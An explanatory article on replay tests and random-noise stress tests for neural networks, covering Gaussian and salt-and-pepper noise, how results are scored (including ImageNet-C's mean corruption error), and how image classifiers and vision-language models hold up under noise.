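# Replaying hard inputs and adding random noise as basic stress tests for neural networks

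## What are replay tests and random-noise tests?

Replay tests and random-noise tests are two simple stress tests for neural networks, meaning tests on inputs that the tester has chosen or altered to be harder than ordinary ones. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process tunes on examples. In a replay test, the tester runs the current model on a saved collection of inputs on which it or an earlier model failed. In a random-noise test, the tester randomly alters ordinary inputs and counts the model's errors. The tester usually adds Gaussian noise, which shifts every input value by a random amount from a bell-shaped distribution, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random fraction of an image's pixels black or white. Neither test requires looking inside the network.

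### Classifiers and test accuracy

The simplest networks to test this way are classifiers, functions that take a list of numbers and return one label from a fixed set. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) writes a classifier as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values in an image and k is the number of possible labels. In MNIST, a standard collection of images of the ten handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so m is 784 and k is 10. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same image always gets the same label.

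Researchers usually measure a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of new images it labels correctly when those images come from the same source as the training images. MNIST sets aside 10,000 digits for this. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, trained a simple convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and measured a test accuracy of 99.22%, so it misread 78 of the digits.

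An average is enough for many purposes, but it counts errors without weighing how serious they are. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. A car that crashes once in ten million miles would be far too dangerous for that company to release, even though 99.99999% of its miles go well.

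Test accuracy can also mislead because the test images share the quirks of the training images, and adding more test images from the same source doesn't fix this. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. If the test photographs have the same ink, relying on it raises the score, but it doesn't help with a patient whom no doctor has examined yet, because that patient has no ink.

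The main finding of D'Amour and colleagues is that networks with nearly equal test accuracy can behave quite differently on stress tests. They trained networks with the same data and the same design, changing only arbitrary details such as the seed (the number that starts off the random choices in training), and found these differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. So you can't tell from test accuracy which of two equally accurate models is better to use. They call this underspecification, meaning that the training task doesn't determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce.

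Their remedy is to test directly for the required behaviour. They sort stress tests into three kinds: comparisons between subgroups of the data, tests on data that differ in some specific way from the training data, and comparisons between an input and a modified copy of it. Noisy images are one of their examples of the second kind. A replay test fits best as a subgroup test, though the subgroup is unusual because it consists of inputs that some model has already got wrong. The classification has since spread to applied work. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, repeats it and cites uses in medical imaging, language and clinical prediction.

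### The two tests on handwritten digits

Suppose a post office is replacing its digit-reading network and has saved 50 images that the old network misread, along with the correct labels. These are hard inputs, meaning that some model has failed on them, though the new one may not. To run a replay test, a tester just runs the new network on the 50 images and checks its answers against the labels. If it gets 41 right, the tester can look at the nine it misread and might find, for example, that six are sevens with a crossbar.

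Next, the tester adds noise to ordinary digits, most of which the new network reads correctly, and runs the network on them again. When Mu and Gilmer applied impulse noise (another name for salt-and-pepper noise) to the 10,000 test digits, their simple network's accuracy fell from 99.22% to 95.20%, and the number of misread digits rose from 78 to 480. Shot noise, which imitates the graininess of a picture taken in low light, lowered accuracy only to 98.26%. Mu and Gilmer found that people could easily read most of the digits the network got wrong across their full set of 15 distortions, which also includes blurs, rotations and fog.

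Researchers still use digit recognition, a small and old problem, for this purpose. *RECAP* (2026) trains its models only on clean digits and tests them on 75 distorted versions of the test set, including some with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. *ConwayNet* (2026), which also proposes a new kind of network, reports results under the same three kinds of noise at nine strengths each.

Replay tests are different from experience replay, which is a method for training agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error. In experience replay, the agent stores its past steps and learns from them again. A replay test leaves the weights unchanged and only records passes and failures. Despite its name, the "prioritized replay" tester used by Uesato and colleagues runs a replay test. It takes a finished agent and reruns it from the starting situations that led to failures during training, most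 recent first.

### Gradients and the attacks that use them

The better-known way to make a classifier fail is to use its gradient to find the input change that will increase its error the most.

To compute one, the tester first needs a number for how badly the network does on an image. This number, the loss, is low when the network gives a high probability to the correct label and high when it doesn't. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter; a negative slope means that the loss falls. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so a computer can find all 784 slopes of a digit together, for a small multiple of the cost of running the network once. (Training uses gradients too, but there the slopes concern the weights. An attacker leaves the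 weights alone and changes the image.)

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software package for testing robustness, give the approximation on which gradient-based attacks rest. For a small change ρ to an image x,

L(x + ρ) ≈ L(x) + ρ · ∇L(x),

where L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. In words: multiply the change in each pixel by that pixel's slope, add up the products, and the sum is roughly how much the loss will rise. Take a toy image of three pixels with slopes 2, −1 and 0.5, and allow each pixel to move by 0.1 in either direction. An attacker who knows the slopes brightens the first pixel, darkens the second and brightens the third, which raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. Someone who picks the directions by coin toss might brighten the first two and darken the third. Then the rise is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, although every pixel has moved just as far.

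One of the attacks in Foolbox does this. It computes the gradient once, moves every pixel by the same amount in the harmful direction, and looks for the smallest amount that makes the network err. Other attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. A successful search produces an adversarial example, an input that the model gets wrong and that differs slightly and deliberately from one it handles correctly. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term for images in 2013, using changes that a person could hardly see.

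A noise test uses none of this information. The tester fixes a distribution beforehand and draws from it, whatever the model. A replay test uses inputs chosen because an earlier model failed on them, so its information about failures predates the current model's run. That information can still be very useful, because mistakes carry over between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples they made for one network also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

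Unlike noise and replay tests, adversarial attacks use the responses of the model under test to decide what to try next. Not all attacks need gradients, and Foolbox includes some that use only the model's output probabilities or only its final label.

### The error set and three questions about it

All of these tests explore a classifier's error set, E. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines E as the set of all inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. If the inputs are 28-by-28 images, each possible image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and E is some region of that space, probably a very complicated one. Nobody can map this region, so a tester can only try points and see whether they fall inside it.

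The definition needs a correct label for every input, including the altered ones. Ford and colleagues assume that a noisy image keeps the label of the clean one. This assumption is harmless for light noise but doubtful once a person can no longer read the digit, so Mu and Gilmer checked their distorted digits by eye.

A tester may want to know whether a model's error set contains any input that matters, how often inputs fall into it, or how close it is to inputs the model gets right. People often mix up these questions, which causes much of the confusion about what a stress test has shown.

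A single misread digit proves that a failure exists, however the tester found it. The nine images from the post office's replay test are as conclusive as any that a clever attack could find. But 50 correct answers out of 50 would show only that those 50 points lie outside E. Uesato and colleagues call the task of finding a failure "failure search" and score a search method by how many attempts it needs to find the first one.

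How often a model fails can only be measured once someone specifies a distribution of inputs. Ford and colleagues write q for a distribution of corrupted images and E for the set of inputs the model gets wrong. They define corruption robustness as P(x ∉ E) for x drawn from q, which is the probability that the model is right on a randomly corrupted input. Mu and Gilmer's network has an estimated corruption robustness of 95.20% under impulse noise, for a failure rate of 4.80%. Under shot noise, the same network's failure rate is 1.74%, because E is unchanged but the new q assigns less probability to it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) therefore defines corruption robustness as an average over many kinds of corruption, ideally weighted by how common each one is in the real world.

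The replay test gives no such rate. The new network failed on nine of the 50 digits, or 18%, but those digits were collected because an earlier network misread them, not drawn at random from the mail. The new network might fail on only a tiny fraction of all other digits.

Ford and colleagues define adversarial robustness as P(d(x, E) > ε), where d(x, E) is the distance from a clean input x to the nearest point of the error set E. This is the share of ordinary inputs with no error within distance ε. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the same contrast as average-case against worst-case performance, though their worst-case formula, read literally, applies the same change to every image. The distance definition is more useful because attacks tailor the change to each image.

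Rauber and colleagues call finding the true minimum distance from an input to an error "close to impossible in any practical setting". If a tester finds an error at distance r, the nearest one is no farther away than r, but a search that finds no error proves nothing about distance, since a better search might have succeeded. They therefore advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that caused an error. Foolbox also uses Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise this way, searching for the weakest noise that makes the model err. The resulting upper bound is valid but usually loose because, as Szegedy and colleagues observed, random sampling around an image rarely finds the small pockets where adversarial examples lie.

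How often noise causes errors and how close the nearest error is to an image are separate measures, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. If a thin sliver of the error set lies right beside an image, the classifier is not adversarially robust there, even though noise almost never lands in the sliver. If the error set is enormous but begins just beyond ε, the image counts as robust, yet heavy noise still produces errors very often. Ford and colleagues argue that the two measures are closely linked in real image classifiers, but that is a finding about those networks and doesn't follow from the definitions.

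An agent that starts twice from the same situation may crash once and drive on the other time, because the world or the agent's own choices involve chance. Language models that pick their words partly at random behave the same way. Uesato and colleagues handle this by giving each starting situation a probability of failure instead of placing it inside or outside a set. The three questions still apply, but passing one rerun of an old failure proves less than it would for a digit classifier.

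### In what sense the simple tests come first

They are older. By 1998 developers of digit readers were training networks on images with randomly inverted pixels and showing that they could cope with very noisy digits. Collecting a model's mistakes for further training, a practice known as hard-negative mining, was also routine in computer vision before Szegedy and colleagues compared their own method to it in 2013. (Research on deliberate attacks against learning systems in general goes back to 2004, as Ford and colleagues note. The small, targeted changes to images came later.)

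Replay tests and noise tests also take much less computation than attacks. A noise test on 10,000 digits takes 10,000 runs of the network and a random number generator, and the post office's replay test took 50 runs. An attack takes more because it has to search for errors. Ford and colleagues allowed 200 gradient steps per sample when they looked for the errors nearest to noisy images. At that rate, an attack on 10,000 digits would take two million gradient computations.

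People usually run replay tests and random-noise tests first, more out of common sense than because of any rule. Foolbox offers noise, stored images and gradient-based attacks without a set order. But it makes sense to start with the quick tests because they might be enough to show that a network can fail, as they would be if it misread one noisy digit in twenty.

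## How is random noise added to an input, and how is the result scored?

A program adds noise to an image by changing the numbers that make it up. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). A 32 by 32 pixel colour image therefore contains n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest). The formulas below divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1.

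### Gaussian noise

For each value xᵢ, the program draws a random number εᵢ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It adds the two and clips the sum:

x̃ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + εᵢ), where εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

About 68% of the noise draws fall within σ of zero, so with σ = 0.1 a mid-grey value of 0.5 usually ends up between 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, because pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In *ConwayNet*, the program then rounds each value down to one of the 256 levels a file can store and rescales the image the same way as the training images.

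Most testers draw a separate random number for each colour channel of each pixel, which puts coloured speckles on a grey surface. To get grey speckles, a tester has to draw one number per pixel and add it to all three channels.

The usual physical reason for adding Gaussian noise is that sensor electronics produce similar errors. A camera makes a small random error whenever it reads out a pixel, and *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, uses Gaussian noise to imitate this read noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that such noise can appear in low light. The imitation is rough because real photographs also contain shot noise, which grows with brightness, while Gaussian noise is equally strong in dark and bright pixels.

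### Salt-and-pepper noise

Here the tester chooses a noise density p, the probability that the program replaces a given value. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, use the standard definition:

x̃ᵢ = 0 with probability p/2,
x̃ᵢ = 1 with probability p/2,
x̃ᵢ = xᵢ with probability 1 − p.

The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each input value. If the number is below p/2, the value becomes 0, and if it is above 1 − p/2, the value becomes 1. Otherwise the value stays the same, so the result doesn't need clipping.

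Hosseini and colleagues apply this rule to each colour channel separately, which produces coloured specks. For example, a grey pixel that loses only its red value turns a dark blue-green. Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, replace whole pixels, which produces black and white specks. At p = 0.1, the whole-pixel version replaces 10% of pixels. In the channel version, a pixel stays unchanged only if all three of its values do, which has probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so about 27% of pixels change. Both versions replace about 307 of the 3,072 values on average.

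This noise is modeled on dead pixels and transmission errors. CrowdCC simulates pixels stuck at a fixed value, and Hendrycks and Dietterich mention bit errors, in which a stored or transmitted 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Neither matches the formula exactly. A dead pixel stays in the same place in every photograph, but a noise test picks new places for each image. A single flipped bit rarely changes a value to exactly 0 or 255.

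### How large the changes are

To compare the two kinds of noise, a tester needs to measure their size. The usual measure is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value.

Before clipping, the square of the Gaussian noise added to each value averages σ². The sum of these squares over n values averages nσ², so the length of the noise vector is about σ√n. With n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, the length is about 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54, an example that Ford and colleagues also use. The length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, because large and small changes average out over thousands of values.

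Clipping makes the change smaller. On a black pixel, half the draws are negative and clipping undoes them, so the expected squared change is only σ²/2. An all-black image of the same size would move by about 3.9 instead of 5.54. Clipping also brightens black areas by about 0.4σ on average and darkens white areas by the same amount, so the noise no longer averages to zero there.

For salt-and-pepper noise, take a value x between 0 and 1. With probability p/2 it drops to 0, a squared change of x². With probability p/2 it jumps to 1, a squared change of (1 − x)². Otherwise it doesn't move. The expected squared change is therefore

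(p/2)(x² + (1 − x)²).

For mid-grey, x = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 and the whole expression equals p/4. With p = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the sum is 3,072 × 0.025 = 76.8, so the length is √76.8, or about 8.8. Mid-grey gives the smallest length. If every value starts at 0 or 1, the bracket equals 1 and the length rises to about 12.4. So replacing a tenth of the values moves this image further than adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to all of them.

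The average absolute change is (p/2)x + (p/2)(1 − x) = p/2, whatever the image, so doubling the change measured in a finished set of noisy images gives an estimate of p. ConwayNet measured an average change of 0.0849 in Mu and Gilmer's salt-and-pepper digits, which suggests a density of about 0.17, or about 133 replaced pixels on a 28-by-28 digit.

Salt-and-pepper noise also lowers contrast. The average value of a pixel that started at x is

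(1 − p)x + p/2,

so the averages of any two pixels lie closer together by a factor of 1 − p than the pixels did before. With p = 0.1, black averages 0.05 and white averages 0.95. No single pixel fades in this way, since each one either keeps its value or loses it completely. But a network whose filters average over neighbouring pixels will receive a paler picture as well as a speckled one. Gaussian noise has this effect only through clipping.

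### Why a median filter removes salt-and-pepper noise

The length of the noise vector is a poor guide to how much information the noise destroys. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 leaves about 90% of the values unchanged and sets the rest to the minimum or maximum. A median filter takes advantage of both facts by replacing each value with the median of the 3-by-3 block around it.

In a flat mid-grey area, the median is wrong only if at least five of the nine values have turned white or at least five have turned black. At p = 0.1, the filter therefore cuts the share of wrong values from one in ten to about one in 15,000. An averaging filter does much worse because a single white value shifts the average of its block by 0.056.

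Gaussian noise is harder to remove because it leaves no value intact. In a flat area, averaging nine values reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/3, while a median filter reduces it only to about 0.41σ. Both filters damage fine detail. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine values in a block, so a 3-by-3 median filter erases it, which matters for thinly written digits.

Hosseini and colleagues showed that filtering noisy images can help a finished system. They used a weighted average of neighbouring pixels for salt-and-pepper noise, and a filter that smooths out fine detail for Gaussian noise. In one example, Google's service labelled a photograph of a gazelle "Ecosystem" after they added salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1. On the filtered copy, the top labels were again "Mammal" and "Gazelle", with the same confidence as on the original. A tester should therefore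 run the complete system, including any filter in front of the network. The order of steps also matters. If the system shrinks images by averaging blocks of four pixels, Gaussian noise added before the shrinking loses half its strength.

### A scoring protocol

The basic score is a pair of accuracies, one on clean images and one on noisy copies of the same images. The clean accuracy is needed because a model with low accuracy on noisy images may have been poor to begin with. It is better still to record the result for every image, because the difference between the two accuracies gives only the net change in errors. For example, Mu and Gilmer's network made 402 more errors when salt-and-pepper noise was added. If the noise also corrected 20 of the original errors, it caused 422 new ones.

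A tester can also count how often the model's label changes, which doesn't require correct labels. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets separate requirements for accuracy and consistency. A model should stay as accurate on altered images as on the originals, and it should give both copies of an image the same label.

Testers should give every model they compare the same noisy images. Rossigneux and colleagues corrupt each image once and pass the same copy to every method. *DISTRACT* (2026), a benchmark built from video, fixes one set of random draws for each frame and uses it at every severity, so a difference in results between two severities can't come from a change in the draws.

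Repeating the test with new random seeds shows how much the draw matters. ConwayNet did this for a new kind of network and an ordinary one, using 1,500 test images and three extra sets of draws. The measured gap between the networks changed by a standard deviation of at most 0.26 percentage points. Retraining the networks mattered far more. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, the gap ranged from 3.1 to 8.9 points across five pairs of networks that differed only in their training seeds. So a claim about a training method needs several trained networks, and redrawing the noise is no substitute. (For a claim that one finished network almost never fails, the number of draws matters a great deal.)

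Testers should use several severities, because one model may do better under light noise and another under heavy noise. They should also report σ or p, not just a level from 1 to 5. The strongest salt-and-pepper noise in *AVID* (2026), a benchmark for spotting tiny flying objects, has p = 0.08, which is milder than level 3 of ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of this kind. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found such mismatches throughout the field. In one case, "level 3" was barely measurable in one piece of software and severe in another.

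The last step is to check that people can still recognise what the images show. Hu and colleagues tested this by asking about 2,000 participants to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including Gaussian noise. From the answers they estimated how much visible change people tolerate, and they require a model to perform as well as it does on clean images only within that range. They measured change with a formula designed to match human perception, because the average squared change doesn't reflect what people see. *SwordBench* (2026) uses a simpler method and leaves out the most severe level of ImageNet-C, because the noise often hides the object.

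### ImageNet-C and its mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They corrupted each photograph in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four that imitate weather or changes in brightness, and four digital distortions such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the image set. Developers aren't supposed to train on these corruptions, but four extra ones are available for tuning.

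The table lists the two types of noise at each level. The "typical change" columns show the root-mean-square change per value, converted from measurements that Becker and colleagues made on a different collection of photographs.

| Level | Gaussian σ | Typical change | Salt-and-pepper p | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.03 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.112 | 0.06 | 0.142 |
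| 3 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.09 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.221 | 0.17 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.294 | 0.27 | 0.300 |

These measurements fit the formulas well. Without clipping, the typical change under Gaussian noise would equal σ. Clipping reduces it by about 5% at level 1 and 23% at level 5. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the typical change triples as p rises ninefold from level 1 to level 5, which is expected because the squared change should be proportional to p. The two types of noise cause almost the same change at level 5, but salt-and-pepper noise causes a clearly larger change at level 1.

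All these levels are strong compared with the noise in working cameras. CrowdCC's heaviest Gaussian noise has σ = 0.05, and its largest share of stuck pixels is 0.0003, a hundredth of ImageNet-C's lowest p. AVID's mildest Gaussian noise, σ ≈ 0.02, was 8 to 17 times the estimated noise in its unaltered colour and infrared images, and ImageNet-C's mildest is four times as strong as AVID's. A low score on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't mean that a model will fail on ordinary photographs.

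To score a model f, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates E over the five levels s of a corruption c. They then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

CE(f, c) = (E₁,c + … + E₅,c of f) ÷ (E₁,c + … + E₅,c of AlexNet).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of these 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Some corruptions are harder than others, and without the division the hard ones would have more influence on the average. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, has an mCE of 76.7%.

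A model can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. To separate this out, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every level before dividing. Suppose that AlexNet's five error rates under some noise add up to 400 points and ResNet-50's to 300. The ordinary ratio is 75%, which looks like a big improvement. But their clean error rates are 43.5% and 23.9%. Subtracting these five times leaves 182.5 and 180.5 points, a ratio of 99%, so noise would cost the newer network almost exactly as much accuracy as it cost AlexNet. (The totals of 400 and 300 are made up; the clean error rates are real.)

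Both versions of the mCE depend on AlexNet's performance and can exceed 100%, so neither is a failure rate. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also reports the plain average of the 75 error rates, which is the failure rate when every corruption and level is equally likely. That isn't true of real cameras.

### Unclear units for σ

A value of σ can only be interpreted if the scale of the pixel values is known. Noise with σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is clearly visible, and the same noise has σ = 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test of Tamil handwriting recognition, gives results for Gaussian noise with "σ = 30", which only makes sense on the 0-to-255 scale and is equivalent to about 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale.

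In other cases, the scale is harder to determine. Rossigneux and colleagues give σ values up to 3.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, yet their formula clips the result to the range 0 to 255. Noise with σ = 3.0 would turn about 87% of mid-grey values fully black or white on the first scale, but would be unnoticeable on the second. Adding noise after standardising the image (subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread) introduces a third scale. ConwayNet's digit images have a spread of 0.5, so noise of 0.1 added after standardising would equal 0.05 on the original scale.

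People also confuse the standard deviation with its square, the variance. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) used the ImageNet-C software and reported Gaussian noise with "variance equal to 0.26". In that software, 0.26 is the standard deviation at level 4, so "variance" is almost certainly a mistake. Anyone who set the variance to 0.26 would use σ = 0.51, nearly twice as much noise.

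### How file storage changes the result

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, and they pointed out that its noisy images are therefore slightly compressed too. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and random noise is mostly fine detail, so compression changes the noise.

Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on images with Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added ImageNet-C's most severe Gaussian noise in memory and passed the images straight to the network, but only 10% accurate on the released JPEG files with the same level of noise. A person can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

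Averaged over all five levels of Gaussian noise, this network's accuracy fell from 67.5% in memory to 40.3% on the files. An ordinary Inception v3 fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%. Training on noise therefore improved accuracy by 27 points in memory but by less than 4 on the files. The network had probably learned to cope with one exact kind of noise, which compression changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the released files because then everyone tests on identical images. The files are also arguably more realistic, since a camera compresses a picture after its sensor adds noise. But a score on them measures resistance to noise and compression together. A tester who wants fixed images with only noise added can save the noisy copies in a lossless format such as PNG, though the files will be much larger.

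## How well do neural networks withstand random noise?

Most vision models lose little accuracy under light noise but a lot under heavy noise. The noise level at which the losses become serious varies widely between models and tasks, and the training method or input size can change it substantially.

### Google's image service in 2017

Hosseini and colleagues tested Google's Cloud Vision service through its public website on 7 April 2017. The service labels photographs, finds faces and reads text. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they added salt-and-pepper noise with a density of 5% and compared the new labels with the original ones. If the labels were not completely different, they raised the density by five percentage points and tried again.

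The labels changed completely at an average noise density of 14.25%, and a density of 35% was enough for every photograph. A density of 14.25% per colour channel changes about 37% of pixels, and 35% changes about 73%. A teapot became "Biology" at 10% and an airplane became "Bird" at 20%, though people could still recognise both easily. Face detection withstood more noise, failing at an average density of 23.8% on 40 portraits. Gaussian noise gave similar results. Filtering the noisy images restored most of the labels, as in the gazelle example, and let the service find the faces again.

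Although the noise is random, raising it until the system fails is a simple search, because the tester uses the service's answers to choose what to try next. The search finds a breaking point for each image, which differs from a failure rate at a fixed noise level because each step gives the service another chance to fail. Suppose an image has a 20% chance of failing at each of the first four densities. Its chance of failing at least once by the fourth is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, about three times the failure rate at that density. Coarse steps can instead make the breaking point look higher than it is, since an image that would break at 11% is recorded as breaking at 15%.

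The test also measured whether the labels changed, not whether they were correct. The top label for one of the clean photographs was "Property", which is a vague description.

### People and networks on the same noisy photographs

Hosseini and colleagues relied on their own judgement that people could still recognise the noisy images. Dodge and Karam (2017) tested this on people in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. They asked 15 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, and gave the same task to three well-known networks: VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. On clean photographs, people and networks did about equally well. The people averaged 92.9%. Dodge and Karam discarded the data of one participant who scored 8%, which is worse than guessing.

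The Gaussian noise ranged from σ = 40 to σ = 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.16 to 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale. The range extended this high because people in a pilot test were still very accurate at σ = 100, which is slightly stronger than the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

People were far more accurate than the networks on the noisy photographs, even when the networks had trained on noisy images. Under heavy noise, the networks without that training classified most photographs as one or two breeds. In this test, a network that always outputs the same breed is right 10% of the time, and one that outputs only two breeds is right at most 20% of the time.

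This matters because noise destroys some information, so a fall in accuracy might be unavoidable. But these photographs still contained enough information for people to name the breed when the networks couldn't. People and networks also confused different breeds, and people lost accuracy faster than networks under blur but more slowly under noise.

The procedure may have exaggerated the gap under lighter noise. Each photograph appeared first with the heaviest noise and was shown again with less noise only if the answer was wrong. A correct answer also counted for all the lighter levels. Someone who guessed at random each time, with a 10% chance of being right, would get credit for 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of photographs by the fifth and lightest noise level, while a network that kept naming the same breed would stay at 10%. This doesn't affect the results at the heaviest level, where everyone had only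 one try.

### Image classifiers since 2025

Dodge and Karam tested three networks. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 networks from a public library, measuring their accuracy on ImageNet images with and without added Gaussian noise. Many are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information across the tokens.

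Neural networks vary widely in how well they withstand random noise. Among the vision transformers in the study's main table, the one that was most accurate under noise dropped from 86.7% accuracy on clean images to 77.5% on noisy ones, while the least accurate dropped from 78.4% to 30.5%. That one is a very small network, but size is only part of the explanation. Two transformers with the same size, patches and input resolution, but different training recipes, scored 86.0% and 84.2% on clean images and 70.9% and 54.9% on noisy ones. The gap between them grew from less than two points to 16.

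Kim and colleagues also looked for design choices that help networks withstand noise. Since averaging weakens Gaussian noise, a network that begins by averaging over larger squares should let less of it through. By this reasoning, widening the patches from 16 to 32 pixels cuts the noise variance to a quarter, and shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels across cuts it to about a third ((224/384)² ≈ 0.34).

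Their measurements support the advice about resolution much better than the advice about patches. The table has 12 pairs of transformers that differ only in input resolution. The higher-resolution network was more accurate on clean images in all 12 pairs, but the lower-resolution one was more accurate on noisy images in nine. Seven pairs differ only in patch size (16 or 32 pixels), and in all seven the network with smaller patches was more accurate on noisy images.

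Kim and colleagues recommend larger patches because they measure robustness by how many places a network climbs in the ranking of all 1,174 networks when they add noise. One transformer with 32-pixel patches climbed from 1,075th to 569th, but it lost 16.5 points of accuracy, almost as many as the 16.9 lost by its counterpart with 16-pixel patches. The counterpart remained more accurate with noise, at 62.2% versus 58.4%. A network near the bottom of a ranking has more places to climb, so I'd trust the accuracies over the ranks.

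One experiment tested pooling, the step in which a network shrinks its internal picture by replacing each small block of values with a single value. The standard ResNet-50 keeps the largest value in each block, which favours whichever value the noise has pushed up most. On noisy photographs of aircraft, it was 27.3% accurate, while a version that took the average was 43.1% accurate. The benefit depends on the data. On photographs of birds, averaging raised accuracy only from 26.1% to 26.8%.

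Kim and colleagues also found that CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, cope worse with noise than transformers trained on labelled images. *SwordBench* reports that one CLIP model's accuracy drops visibly from level 3 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and from level 4 of its shot noise. Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness to its preprocessing, which divides pixel values by a smaller number and so magnifies the noise by up to 1.91 times. This can't fully explain the weakness, because the same division also magnifies the image's own pixel values.

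Random noise does surprisingly little harm in some tasks. One is finding the forged parts of a photograph, which might seem to depend on the fine detail that noise hides. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) adapted DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, to this task. Under the strongest Gaussian noise tested, the best-performing version's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed pixels and false alarms, fell only from 0.907 to 0.892.

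### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Anyone can download these models, so the results don't cover the leading commercial ones. The study altered the images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths. Its main results cover nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning first.

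On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, these nine models answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly with clean images. The weakest Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02, raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points. That is one or two of the 869 questions in the sample, so the increase is probably not meaningful.

Saxena and colleagues list the five alterations that harmed each model most at the strongest settings, which for noise were σ = 0.10 and a salt-and-pepper density of 0.08. Neither kind of noise appears in any of the nine lists for MMBench. Each therefore lowered any model's score by at most 12.7 points, and the largest Qwen model's by at most 5.7, though the actual drops may be much smaller.

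Changes to the geometry of the image did far more damage than noise. Enlarging the image by a factor of six lowered every model's score by between 26 and 34 points, and warping it like a rubber sheet lowered scores by between 23 and 29. Turning it upside down lowered them by 10.3 points on average. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points at its lowest strength and by less at its highest. Saxena and colleagues suggest that noise does less harm because it leaves everything in its place, so the contents of each patch are still roughly like those the model was trained on.

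That may be right, but the ranking also depends on the noise strengths they chose. Their strongest Gaussian noise falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, and their strongest salt-and-pepper noise between levels 2 and 3. Shot noise, which they made much stronger, did appear in several of the lists. Under the usual formula, their strongest shot noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a mid-grey pixel, three times that of their strongest Gaussian noise. It lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the InternVL models' scores by 12.4 on average, but the Qwen and Molmo models' scores by only 5.1 and 5.6. The results show that these models tolerate mild noise and some families tolerate strong noise much better than others.

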